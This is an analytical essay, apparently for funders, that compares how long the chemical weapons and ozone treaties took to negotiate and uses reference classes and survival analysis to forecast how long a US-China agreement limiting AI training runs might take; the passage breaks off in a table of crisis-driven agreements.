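The most contentious part of the American draft was challenge inspection. Routine inspectors visit sites a government has declared, whereas in a challenge inspection one party sends inspectors to a place where it suspects another of cheating. The draft gave the host 48 hours' notice and no right to refuse. But it applied this rule only to sites under government control, because the US Constitution restricts searches of private property. The rule would therefore have opened nearly all of Soviet industry but much less of American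 industry. In 1986 the United States extended it to private firms that supplied a government, but Soviet negotiators wanted every private plant included.

The Soviet position had already begun to shift. In 1982 the Soviet Union accepted regular inspection of the destruction of stocks, and in 1984 it agreed to let inspectors stay permanently at the destruction sites. Most of the change came in 1987. In March the Soviet government admitted for the first time that it had chemical weapons, and in April it said it had stopped making them. On 6 August Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze accepted challenge inspections with no right of refusal. Two months later, about 130 representatives from 51 countries toured a Soviet chemical weapons site at Shikhany.

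This surprised people who followed the talks closely. That December, the Federation of American Scientists wrote that the Soviets had agreed, "contrary to expectations", to all the major inspection provisions in the American draft. In recollections gathered by ADST, the lead American negotiator, Allen Holmes, also calls his Soviet colleagues' cooperation surprising.

UNIDIR attributes the change mainly to events inside the Soviet bloc, where Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985. It also gives some credit to a British compromise of 1986, which would have let a state refuse an inspection in exceptional cases if it offered another way to show that it was complying. The compromise was probably not decisive, because the Soviet government accepted the stricter American version instead.

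### Five more years to finish the text

Negotiators took another five years to finish the text after Soviet acceptance, which should have removed the main obstacle. Part of the delay was technical, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is both a solvent in printing inks and a precursor of mustard gas. Negotiators therefore sorted chemicals into three lists by risk, as Sweden had proposed in 1985, and set different rules for each. A state may make no more than a tonne a year in total of the most dangerous chemicals, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. Plants that make the common industrial chemicals on the lowest-risk list declare their output if it exceeds 30 tonnes a year, and may receive random visits.

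Companies feared losing trade secrets to inspectors. The main American chemical industry association endorsed the treaty in October 1987 and asked for strict protection of confidential information. From 1988, many governments ran trial inspections at chemical plants in their own countries and brought the results to Geneva. Industry groups from around the world first jointly endorsed the treaty in Canberra in September 1989. UNIDIR attributes industry's late involvement to the sudden progress of 1986 and 1987, when a treaty that had seemed remote began to look achievable. So some of the technical work started late because hardly anyone had expected to need it.

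The rest of the delay came more from Washington. Once the Soviet Union had accepted the American proposal, American officials looked harder at it and worried that foreign inspectors might learn unrelated military secrets, such as the design of stealth aircraft. After six practice challenge inspections at very sensitive sites, British officials proposed "managed access" in 1990, which lets the host cover equipment, log off computers and have inspectors pick a random sample of buildings. Even so, Graham Cooper, technical adviser to the British delegation, wrote in *Inspections on Request* (1990) that the scope of these inspections remained a particular difficulty. In July 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan put forward a softer scheme, which became the basis of the final rules.

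The United States also wanted to keep some of its weapons for longer. It had begun assembling a new type of shell in December 1987, after pausing production in 1969. In 1989 Bush, by then president, proposed that both superpowers keep 2% of their stocks until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined the ban. On 1 June 1990 Bush and Gorbachev signed an accord to stop production and cut each side's stock to 5,000 tons by 2002. The preamble to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Agreement on Destruction and Non-Production of Chemical Weapons* (1990) commits both countries to "make every effort" towards a worldwide treaty. The two countries never ratified the accord, and it still left open whether they would destroy their last few hundred tons.

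On 13 May 1991, soon after coalition troops had fought an Iraqi army that possessed chemical weapons, Bush gave up the reserve stock and the right to retaliate with such weapons. He also asked the conference to set a target date and to stay in continuous session if necessary. Negotiators finished the text less than sixteen months later.

In March 1992 Australia presented a full draft with compromises on the open points, and in June the German chairman, Adolf von Wagner, replaced the bracketed passages with a complete text. According to a late paper from the Conference on Disarmament, as the Geneva body was now called, delegates still disagreed about the monitoring of ordinary chemical plants, some details of challenge inspection, and export controls, and on the last day of the session they were still arguing over seats on the new organisation's executive council. The conference adopted the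 text on 3 September 1992.

### Building an inspectorate while waiting for ratifications

In January 1993, 130 states signed the convention and set up a Preparatory Commission in The Hague to build the inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), before the treaty entered into force. The treaty entered into force in April 1997. John Walker, a former British official, writes in *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making* that these four years were spent finishing tasks left over from the negotiations and building up the organisation.

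The treaty's terms suggest that the inspectorate did not need four years. The treaty would enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature. The drafters thus allowed the Commission two years, and the treaty could have entered into force in January 1995. Hungary deposited the 65th ratification only on 31 October 1996, so slow ratification added more than two years, whatever the Commission did. Some governments may have delayed ratifying until they knew the detailed rules, in which case the Commission's slowness contributed, but Ian Kenyon's account gives no sign of that.

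Kenyon, who ran the Commission's secretariat, acknowledges that the Commission spent three years negotiating with the Dutch government over a building. Its final report had 63 paragraphs of unresolved issues, including what counted as a "low concentration" of a chemical. But when the treaty entered into force, it had 175 staff, and 148 trainee inspectors were near the end of a six-month course. The OPCW started inspecting with most of the issues still unresolved, so an inspectorate can evidently do useful work before its rulebook is complete.

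The United States ratified the chemical weapons treaty four days before it entered into force, after a long fight in the Senate, and Russia followed that November. American chemical companies submitted no declarations for about three years because Congress was slow to pass the necessary law. This annoyed countries whose plants were already being inspected while American competitors' plants were not.

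Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, according to EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons*. They were supposed to destroy it all by 2007. OPCW (2023) confirmed that a plant in Kentucky destroyed the last declared munition on 7 July 2023, more than 26 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force. VOA, the US government broadcaster, says the American destruction programme took over 30 years.

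Most of the benefit came much sooner. Within two years of entry into force, inspectors had checked 8.4 million munitions and containers and confirmed that all 59 declared production plants were out of action. The stocks were still dangerous, but their owners could not easily use them in secret. The inspections did not give the same assurance about undeclared weapons, as became clear in Syria after the OPCW's emergency work there in 2013.

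### Ozone, from a theory to a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use in the 1930s. They were cheap, stable and non-toxic, and companies put them in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists in California, worked out that this stability made CFCs a threat to the ozone layer. CFCs do not break down in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where strong radiation splits them and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom breaks apart an ozone molecule and is then free to break apart another. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so a thinner layer would mean more cancer.

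Some countries restricted CFCs on their own before the treaty. In 1977 Congress empowered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance it could reasonably expect to harm the ozone layer, without having to prove the harm. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays the following year, and Canada, Sweden and Norway introduced bans around the same time. These bans gave the four countries a reason to want others bound by similar rules. In *The Battle of Montreal*, Giovanni Militello (2019) argues that the protocol was a tool for imposing on the world a level of protection that the United States already enforced at home.

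The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) set up a negotiating group in 1981. According to the table of contents of Andersen and Sarma's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2002), the group discussed a first draft in 1982 and a first specific proposal to control CFCs in 1983. The negotiations led to the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which committed states to cooperate on research but did not limit any chemicals.

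In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Richard Benedick (2005) blames the lack of controls mainly on the European Community. Benedick was the chief American negotiator, so this is one side's account, but some of the details support the charge. Company executives sat on official European delegations, and the Americans once found a Community negotiating instruction on the letterhead of the French producer Atochem. Japan and the Soviet Union also opposed controls. Many poorer countries took no interest, and an Indian diplomat told Benedick that the issue was a "rich man's problem".

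*Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a student essay that draws on Benedick's book of the same name, says a resolution at the Vienna meeting asked UNEP to hold workshops on the costs and effects of possible controls, then reopen talks with a target of 1987 for a binding protocol. The workshops took place in 1986.

Diplomats had already set the 1987 target when, two months after Vienna, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. According to Benedick, most scientists treated this "ozone hole" as an anomaly during the negotiations, because it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. The discovery surely helped to keep the issue in the news, and popular histories such as IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* begin with it and the alarm it caused. How much it shortened the talks is a guess, and Benedick has some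 reason to play down its effect because he admires the treaty's foresight.

A clearer turning point came in September 1986, when an American coalition of about 500 companies that made or used CFCs accepted international controls. The companies had a commercial motive as well as a scientific one. State Department officials expected that without a treaty, the courts would force the EPA to impose cuts on American firms alone. A treaty would bind their foreign competitors too.

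Formal talks opened in December 1986. The hardest argument was over whether to cut CFCs by 20% or 50%, and much of it took place in Washington, as documents in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show. The State Department and the EPA wanted 50%. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led a group of officials who questioned the science and opposed the second stage of cuts. In May 1987 the president's economic advisers, initially sceptical, estimated that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits around 100 times the cost. They thought the further 30% would save another 78,700 lives and was also worth doing. In late June Reagan sided with the State Department on every point.

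On 16 September 1987, 24 states and the European Community signed the protocol. Benedick later recalled that even during the talks, few observers had thought strong controls possible. The protocol needed only eleven ratifications, provided that those parties accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. It met these conditions in time to enter into force on 1 January 1989.

### How the parties tightened a weak first text

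The 1987 protocol would not have saved the ozone layer. It covered eight chemicals and, as The Foreign Service Journal's *Climate Change Negotiations* (2010) notes, required only a 50% cut by 1999. CFCs last for decades, so half the old emissions would still have raised chlorine levels. In March 1988 an international panel found that ozone had already thinned over North America, Europe and much of Asia, and that CFCs and related chemicals were responsible. Scientists now thought that holding chlorine at three parts per billion would leave the Antarctic hole permanent, and that the level had to fall to about two. An early academic assessment, *Global environmental politics*, warned that praise for the treaty might be premature.

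The negotiators had prepared for this by arranging for independent panels to regularly review the science and the available technology, and for the parties to meet and act on the findings. The parties could speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list through an "adjustment", which binds every party without further ratification. Adding a chemical required a formal amendment, which each state had to ratify.

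In London in 1990, the parties agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000 in industrialised countries and created a fund to help poorer countries do the same on a later schedule. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the 2000 date forward to 1996. The list of controlled chemicals eventually grew from eight to more than 90. In Kigali in 2016, the parties also agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons, which are CFC substitutes that do not deplete ozone but trap a lot of heat.

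Each round made the next one easier. Manufacturers could see from the 1987 cuts that the market for CFCs would shrink, so research into substitutes became profitable. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes in Washington. AT&T soon announced that it could clean circuit boards with a compound derived from citrus fruit. Once companies had alternatives to sell, they had less reason to oppose a full ban. The treaty's design was only part of the reason the cuts deepened, since the evidence of ozone damage also grew more alarming. If the evidence had been reassuring, the same procedure might have left the cuts at 50%.

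The ozone and chemical weapons negotiations took fairly similar amounts of time to produce adequate rules. UNEP's negotiators needed about six years to agree on the weak 1987 text, nine for a full phase-out and eleven for the Copenhagen schedule. The Geneva working group needed twelve and a half years to agree on a complete chemical weapons ban. The ozone treaty's advantage was that production of ozone-depleting chemicals began to fall while the parties were still arguing about the remaining rules.

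The ozone layer is now recovering slowly. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, ranks the 2025 Antarctic hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. One mild year is weak evidence of recovery because weather affects the size of the hole, and *The hole in the ozone layer is healing* (Adam Kovac, 2026) reports that extreme weather may be slowing the recovery. But the WMO's secretary-general, Celeste Saulo, says the layer has been recovering since 2000 and expects it to recover fully within decades (王, 2026, *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效*, Xinhua news agency). Full recovery would then come some 80 or 90 years after Molina and Rowland's paper.

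### What made the difference

| | Chemical weapons | Ozone |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | Few states with stockpiles, but thousands of plants able to make ingredients | A small number of large companies |
| Substitutes | None that armies saw as equivalent | Soon available, and profitable |
| Cost | Destruction estimated at $15 billion for the United States alone | Lower than expected |
| Inspection | International inspectors at military and private sites | National reporting of production and trade |
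| Great powers | Needed agreement between Cold War rivals | Main dispute between allies |
| Science | Harm undisputed | Theory unproven in 1987 |
| Starting weak | Considered and rejected | Built into the treaty |

The need for inspection is probably the main reason the chemical weapons ban took longer. The biological weapons treaty, which has no inspections, fills less than four pages in a standard reference book, by Kenyon's count. The chemical weapons treaty fills 103, and most of the disputes that lasted until 1992 were about what inspectors could see. The ozone treaty avoided these disputes because governments report their own production, imports and exports. A small CFC leak or a little smuggling poses no military threat, so the parties could tolerate some cheating. Scientists can also measure CFCs in the air, which is how they detected a rise in illegal emissions in 2018 and traced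 much of it to eastern China.

Great-power relations also explain part of the difference, although their effect is difficult to separate from that of inspection. The Soviet Union feared that Western inspectors would spy because it was in a cold war with the countries sending them, and it accepted the same inspections once the hostility eased. The ban still took five years of work after 1987, which supports Walker's statement that the end of the Cold War helped only "in part". The Soviet Union also opposed deep cuts in the ozone talks, but it made too small a share of the world's CFCs to block a treaty. The countries that signed in 1987 accounted for the vast majority of production, according to The Foreign Service Journal.

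Concentrated production also meant that governments that wanted to end CFCs had to win over only a few firms, which could hope to sell the replacements. A ban on chemical weapons offered the chemical industry no comparable gain. According to Kenyon, industry leaders supported the ban largely for the sake of their reputation, and they accepted the paperwork and inspections that came with it. Armies lost a weapon, and their governments had to pay to destroy it.

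Scientific agreement explains less of the difference than people usually assume. The chemical weapons talks dragged on even though everyone knew what nerve gas did, and the ozone negotiators agreed on cuts before the theory of ozone depletion was proven. But the ozone negotiators shared a body of evidence, including a three-volume assessment by about 150 scientists from several countries, so they debated how much risk to accept and spent less time arguing about whose figures to believe.

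Japan's 1974 draft proposed that the chemical weapons ban start weak, as the ozone treaty did, but the superpowers dropped the idea later in the decade when they agreed that the ban should be comprehensive. Their reason was that a partial weapons ban can leave an honest party worse armed than a rival that keeps the permitted types. A partial cut in CFCs is worth having because half as much CFC does roughly half as much damage, whoever emits it. Japan's approach might still have got inspectors into some factories a decade earlier, and the experience might have calmed fears about the rest. But the biological weapons treaty counts against it. States signed that treaty without inspections in 1972, intending to do better on chemical weapons, and never managed to strengthen it.

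### Waiting time and working time

A long negotiation includes two kinds of delay. Waiting time is when a government whose consent is essential refuses terms the others would accept. Working time is what people need to draft, test and build even when all those governments want a deal. More staff or money can shorten working time directly, but can shorten waiting time only by changing a government's mind.

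| Period | Where the time mostly went | Support for this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, 1968–1980 | Waiting: little pressure and no working group | Strong |
| Chemical weapons, 1980–1987 | Waiting for Soviet consent to inspection, with useful drafting meanwhile | Strong on the dispute, weaker on whether it was the real obstacle |
| Chemical weapons, 1987–1992 | Working on industrial inspection, and waiting for American concessions | Both are well documented, but the shares are a guess |
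| Chemical weapons, 1993–1997 | Waiting for ratifications while building the inspectorate | Strong, from the treaty's own terms |
| Ozone, 1974–1981 | Research and national bans | Moderate |
| Ozone, 1981–1986 | Waiting for producers, especially in Europe, with some research and workshops | Moderate, and largely from an American negotiator |
| Ozone, 1986–1987 | Bargaining over the size of the cuts | Strong |
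| Ozone, 1987–1989 | Ratification | Strong |

About 19 of the 29 years that the chemical weapons ban took had passed before the Soviet Union accepted challenge inspection, and most of those 19 years were spent waiting. UNIDIR questions who was blocking the talks, but if American and British generals were also content to keep their weapons, negotiators were still waiting, only for more than one government.

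For a funder, the more useful number is how long the chemical weapons treaty took once the superpowers agreed on the principle. It took about seven and a half years, counting from Shevardnadze's speech in August 1987 to January 1995, the earliest the convention could have entered into force. That figure includes some waiting, chiefly for Bush to give up the reserve stock, but leaves out the drafting before 1987, which shortened the later work. For ozone, the equivalent period, from American industry's change of position to entry into force, was a little over two years. If the main parties to an AI treaty agreed on the principle at the end of 2026, the treaty would enter into force in early 2029 at the ozone pace and in the middle of 2034 at the chemical weapons pace.

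Some of the seven and a half years was avoidable. Governments could have run trial inspections of chemical plants in the 1970s, when they already knew that inspection was the main dispute. They could also have tested earlier whether a host can let inspectors into a secret site without giving away its secrets. Britain learned much about this from six practice visits. None of this would have made Brezhnev's government accept inspectors, but governments would have known more by 1987 about how inspections could work.

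## How long do international agreements usually take?

The nuclear, chemical and ozone treaties are famous partly because they were difficult, so they may be a poor guide to how long agreements usually take. Multilateral agreements since 1945 took 2.9 years on average to go from a first written proposal to signature, compared with 9.7 years for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Oliver Guest, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, reported that average in 2023, using data compiled by the political scientist Nicole Simonelli.

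The 2.9-year figure covers only agreements that states eventually signed. A funder estimating whether a proposed agreement will exist by a certain date also has to account for proposals that are never signed.

### What makes talks longer

Gilligan and Simonelli (2006) wrote in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* that scholars knew very little about how states bargain over multilateral agreements, because nobody had collected data on a large number of them. For 170 agreements, they recorded how long the talks lasted, who made the first proposal and how many states took part.

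In *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, Simonelli (2011) used 168 agreements to test what lengthens negotiations. Her main finding was that security negotiations took longer when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, while negotiations on other subjects took less time. One possible reason is that governments propose the security agreements they badly want themselves, leaving international bodies with those that nobody is in a hurry to settle. If so, having a government rather than the United Nations propose an AI treaty would not in itself speed up the negotiations.

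Trade negotiations are better documented. In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, the economists Moser and Rose searched news reports on 88 regional trade agreements between 1988 and 2009 for the dates when governments announced talks and when they reached a deal. The average gap was 28 months. Talks took longer when more countries took part and when the countries were from different regions, and less time when the countries were richer or more open to trade.

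Their statistical model estimates the rate at which ongoing talks reach a deal. In the model, doubling the number of countries cuts that rate by about 36%, and including countries from more than one region halves it. A deal between the United States and China would benefit from having only two parties, but would be slowed by their being in different regions.

World trade rounds have taken longer as more countries have joined. The first round, in 1947, had 23 participants and took six months. The Uruguay Round had 123 and took 91 months. The Doha Round opened in November 2001 with even more members and was still unfinished when Moser and Rose wrote more than ten years later. Later rounds also covered harder subjects than tariffs, so the number of countries explains only part of the slowdown.

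Two-party deals can be quick. The World Economic Forum's *With Brexit in mind, just how long do trade deals take* (2016) reports figures from the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, for 20 bilateral US trade deals. On average, the deals took a year and a half to agree and more than three and a half years to reach implementation. The deal with Jordan took only four months to negotiate, but Jordan had little bargaining power, and neither side feared losing a war because the other had secretly broken the agreement.

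More demanding agreements take longer to negotiate, at least between democracies. Across 198 trade negotiations after 1990, talks between democracies took longer the further the new deal went beyond what the countries had accepted in earlier deals. There was no such pattern in talks between less democratic countries.

*Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation* (1998), by the political scientist James Fearon, offers a theory of why ambitious agreements take longer to reach. In Fearon's model, states first bargain over terms and then live under them. The second phase is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating once but both do better if they keep cooperating. Earlier theorists had argued that cooperation is more likely when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, since a cheat has more to lose. Fearon agreed that a long future makes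 a deal easier to enforce, but pointed out that it also makes good terms worth more, which gives governments reason to hold out longer for them. Ignoring interest, a concession worth $1 billion a year is worth $5 billion over five years and $30 billion over thirty.

By this logic, a permanent limit on AI would take longer to negotiate than a three-year limit with an option to renew. The parties would later argue over renewal, but the first limits would already be in effect.

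### Signed but not ratified

Most of these figures cover only the time up to a deal or a signature, and a treaty can stall before it enters into force. The Union of International Associations counted 179 multilateral treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General up to June 1968, of which only 138 were in force. Some of the other 41 were probably just too new to have taken effect.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether a treaty's design affects ratification. *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (Onderco and Vignoli, 2025) examines how long states took to ratify such treaties between 1976 and 2020. States were slower to join treaties that imposed strong obligations, but faster to join those that were precisely worded or that delegated authority to a third party, such as an inspectorate. Rivalry with another state also slowed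 ratification, so an agreement meant to restrain two rivals may take longer.

In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) looked instead at the share of signatories that had not ratified, using a database of 128 arms control agreements from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. They found no statistically significant relationship between that share and the number of verification mechanisms, provisions for settling disputes, or whether the agreement was bilateral or multilateral. They suspect that domestic politics explains why some signatories don't ratify, though their evidence for that comes from individual cases and earlier research.

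The two results can both be true, because a design feature can affect how fast states ratify without affecting how many eventually do. Neither result supports the common fear that inspections deter states. In the Uppsala data, treaties with more verification had slightly smaller gaps, though the correlation was weak. But states choose which treaties to sign, and a government that fears inspections may never sign.

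A large gap between signatures and ratifications is not always serious. The Outer Space Treaty has been in force since 1967, although about 27% of its signatories in the Uppsala database had not ratified it. An agreement between the United States and China would need only two governments, but ratifying a treaty in the United States requires the support of two-thirds of the Senate, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues call the highest bar among democracies. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political agreement designed to avoid that vote, and President Trump later withdrew from it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think delay in China comes more from strategic calculation and from bargaining between the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies.

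### Guest's forecast for the United States and China

Guest collected his averages to estimate how long the United States and China would take to agree on limits for AI training runs, the large computations that produce new models. The agreement he had in mind, which could be a formal treaty or something looser, would prohibit runs likely to produce powerful misaligned systems. Officials would judge the danger by proxies such as the size of a run, and would check compliance with on-site inspections and mechanisms built into chips.

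Guest thought such an agreement was politically infeasible in early 2023. He thought it would first need a "risk awareness moment", after which concern about extreme AI risk is high enough among the relevant people to make drastic measures possible, though not inevitable. An accident or an influential speech could cause one, and the concern could build suddenly or slowly. He gave a 90% chance that the agreement would require such a moment among policy elites in at least one of the two countries, and a 60% chance that it would also require one among the general public.

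He then took the average duration of five groups of past agreements, known as reference classes, and weighted each by how relevant he thought it was.

| Reference class | What Guest timed | Mean years | Weight | Mean × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow | Formal talks to signature | 3.4 | 10% | 0.34 |
| First agreements on key types of nuclear weapon (SALT I, the INF Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty) | Formal talks to signature | 3.9 | 20% | 0.78 |
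| Safeguards agreements of richer countries | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to safeguards in force | 9.4 | 20% | 1.88 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | First written proposal to signature | 2.9 | 20% | 0.58 |
| Those on security that a great power proposed | First written proposal to signature | 3.2 | 30% | 0.96 |

The last column adds up to 4.54, or about four and a half years.

The safeguards class supplies over 40% of that total, but it measures something different from the other classes. It covers the time from when a country joins an existing treaty until an inspection agreement enters into force. The other four classes contribute 2.66 years on a combined weight of 80%, so their average is 3.3 years. An AI agreement would need inspections too, so the 9.4-year safeguards figure should stay in the forecast, but it fits better as a warning about delays after signature than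 as part of an average of times to signature.

Guest then adjusted his average for AI, mainly because he expected leaders who feared a catastrophe to negotiate faster than past leaders had. He also expected technology to speed up negotiations somewhat, since language models might find compromises that negotiators had missed, and preparation to help a little. Other factors could slow negotiations down. He thought AI was somewhat harder to verify than most of the weapons in his sample, and noted that international agreements had become rarer since the Cold War. Frightened leaders might also delay on purpose while they learned which safety measures worked.

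His final estimate was about four years from the risk awareness moment to signature, with a 90% interval of two to eight years. He pictured a roughly lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow outcomes. A lognormal curve that fits his numbers gives about a 25% chance of signature within three years and 70% within five.

These odds apply only if the two governments negotiate seriously, and Guest defined serious talks as ones that would eventually succeed unless catastrophe struck first. He put the chance of such talks at around 40%, multiplying a 60% chance that the United States and some allies would informally settle on what they wanted by a 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow. Even the 40% assumed risk awareness moments among elites and the public in both countries, and at least ten experienced people working mainly on getting the agreement. Combining the two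 estimates gives about a 10% chance of a signature within three years and 28% within five, so the forecast is much less hopeful than it sounds when only the four-year figure is quoted.

Guest acknowledged several weaknesses. His data left out progress made before formal negotiations began. Some of his classes overlapped (SALT I, for example, belongs to two), which makes the combined data look less varied than they should. He had no estimate of how much time would pass between a risk awareness moment and a catastrophe, so he could not say whether four years would be soon enough.

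He also thought it 70% likely that, within six months of signature, the agreement would be in force or the parties would be mostly following it informally. This looks optimistic. He said he had not checked how long verification usually takes to set up, and his own safeguards class suggests it can take years. Frightened governments might well move faster than West Germany or Japan did in the 1970s, but they would be trying to inspect a technology that inspectors have much less experience with.

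### The bias from counting only successes

Guest gave a separate figure for failed talks, but most averages leave them out because researchers build their samples from lists of signed agreements. Moser and Rose, for example, included only trade deals that states had signed and reported to the World Trade Organization. Failed talks tend to be longer, so leaving them out makes the average too low.

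Arms control has several such cases. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. The UN General Assembly adopted it in September 1996, after the Geneva disarmament conference failed to reach consensus, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999. According to Global Issues' *Arms Trade Treaty May Take Years to Be Legally Binding* (2013), it had still not met the conditions for entry into force 17 years after adoption. All 44 listed states must ratify it first, and 30 years after adoption some still have not. Negotiators wrote the text in less than three years, so a dataset that stops at signature would record the treaty as a fast success even though it is still not in force.

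The General Assembly called in 1993 for a fissile material cut-off, a ban on making uranium and plutonium for weapons, but the Geneva conference has never negotiated a text. Wan, Tefera and colleagues write in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that the attempt to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention ended in 2001, when major powers blocked the draft protocol.

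Counting only finished negotiations can make agreements seem quicker to reach than they are. Suppose that ten negotiations begin. Six finish, after 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 12 years. The other four are still open when someone collects the data, after 5, 20, 25 and 30 years. The median for the six finished negotiations is 4.5 years, but three of the ten have already lasted at least 20 years.

Medical statisticians face the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive, and their standard solution is the Kaplan-Meier method. It counts each unfinished case until observation ends. Each time a negotiation finishes, we take the fraction of the talks then under way that remain open and multiply our running estimate of the share still open by it.

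| Year | Talks under way just before | Finish that year | Fraction left open | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 70% |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 60% |
| 8 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 48% |
| 12 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 36% |

The number of negotiations under way falls by two between years 5 and 8, because one finished at five years and another was only five years old when the data ended. The median is 8 years, when the estimated share still open first drops to half or below. This is nearly twice the median for finished negotiations alone. The estimated share still open never falls below 36%, so the data provide no evidence that the remaining third will ever finish.

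The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that a case that drops out of the data would have had the same prospects as the cases that remain. This is reasonable for a negotiation that started late but wrong for one that collapsed. Suppose ten talks begin, five collapse after a year, and the other five end in a signature in year three. The method would drop the five failures after the first year and, because all the remaining talks succeed, estimate that 100% of agreements are signed within three years. The true figure is 50%. When talks can collapse, it is better to treat collapse as a separate outcome and report the share of all talks that had succeeded by each year.

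Any estimate that includes failed negotiations requires someone to decide which ones have failed. The Baruch Plan failed in the 1940s, but the IAEA took up part of its purpose in 1957. Historians could count this as a failure followed by a quick success or as a single negotiation that lasted eleven years. Many proposals never reach a negotiating table, so they leave few records. Guest looked hard for data on how often proposed agreements come about and was more than 90% confident that nobody had published a good dataset. The averages for signed agreements are therefore too short as forecasts for new proposals, but nobody knows by how much.

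### Agreements with inspectors have become rare

The samples also mix agreements that need inspectors with many that do not. Wan and colleagues sorted the Uppsala database's 128 arms control agreements, which date from 1817 to 2021, into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body such as the IAEA can check what states report. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks. At the third, parties can only raise concerns with each other. The fourth level, which has no oversight, is the largest group, with nearly 40% of the agreements.

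Countries have almost stopped making new agreements with independent verification. Wan and colleagues count 17 in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two was New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and expired in February 2026 without a successor. The INF Treaty, which had banned a whole class of American and Russian missiles, collapsed in 2019.

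The researchers attribute the pattern to a brief period, now over, when states that were very vulnerable to each other also trusted each other. Trust seems to be only a partial explanation, since governments that trust each other have less need for inspectors. The 1990s were also unusual because the end of the Cold War let states finish work that had waited for years, including the chemical weapons ban, so some decline was likely afterwards. The analysis came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and closer study may change the exact counts. But the drop from 17 to none is too big to depend on how the researchers classified a few treaties.

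This makes the older averages less reliable for AI. Many of the agreements they include date from periods when great powers were still signing verified treaties, and Guest made only a small adjustment for the change since the Cold War.

Wan and colleagues suggest that states can negotiate a treaty without reluctant great powers. In 2007, a group of states frustrated with the veto in existing talks began a separate process to ban cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs. They agreed on the goal first, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes and included campaign groups. The convention opened for signature in December 2008 and now has, by their count, 111 signatories. The United States, Russia and China have not signed. For autonomous weapons, which many countries can build, a treaty without the great powers might still create a useful norm. It would do much less to control the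 most advanced AI models, because the companies that build them are mostly American and Chinese.

### Whether treaties achieve their aims

Even a treaty agreed in time may have no effect. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises for policymakers a review of 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. The Convention on the Rights of the Child, for instance, was associated with an increase in child labour, perhaps because repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for breaking them.

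Averages like these can hide successes. Researchers usually estimate a treaty's effect by comparing countries that joined with countries that did not, which hardly works for the Montreal Protocol because every country has joined. Security treaties are also hard to study because they often aim to prevent events that are rare anyway.

The review also compared treaty designs. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were associated with better results, while provisions for oversight, transparency and complaints were not. This finding may understate how much inspection would help an AI treaty, because governments tend to demand inspectors where the temptation to cheat is strongest, and treaties that deal with those problems are harder to make work. Enforcement also depends on someone detecting breaches.

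Some of a treaty's benefit could come years before it is binding. Poirier and Hoffman report larger effects in studies that measured from signature than in those that measured from ratification or entry into force. They suggest that negotiating and signing may change behaviour more than the legal steps that follow. Governments may also sign when they are already about to change course, in which case less of the change is due to the signature. An AI treaty would probably bring less early benefit than most, because a government that feared losing a race would want its rival's data centres inspected before it slowed down.

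## Can a crisis shorten the process?

Guest expected frightened leaders to negotiate faster than past leaders had. In the five cases below, governments agreed on a text within fifteen months of a shock or a decision to act, and in one case within four weeks.

| Agreement | Clock starts | Time to agreed text | Text to force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet hotline | End of the Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | 8 months | Same day |
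| Partial Test Ban Treaty | End of the Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | 9 months | 2.5 months |
| Two conventions on nuclear accidents | Chernobyl, April 1986 | 5 months | 1 month and 5 months |
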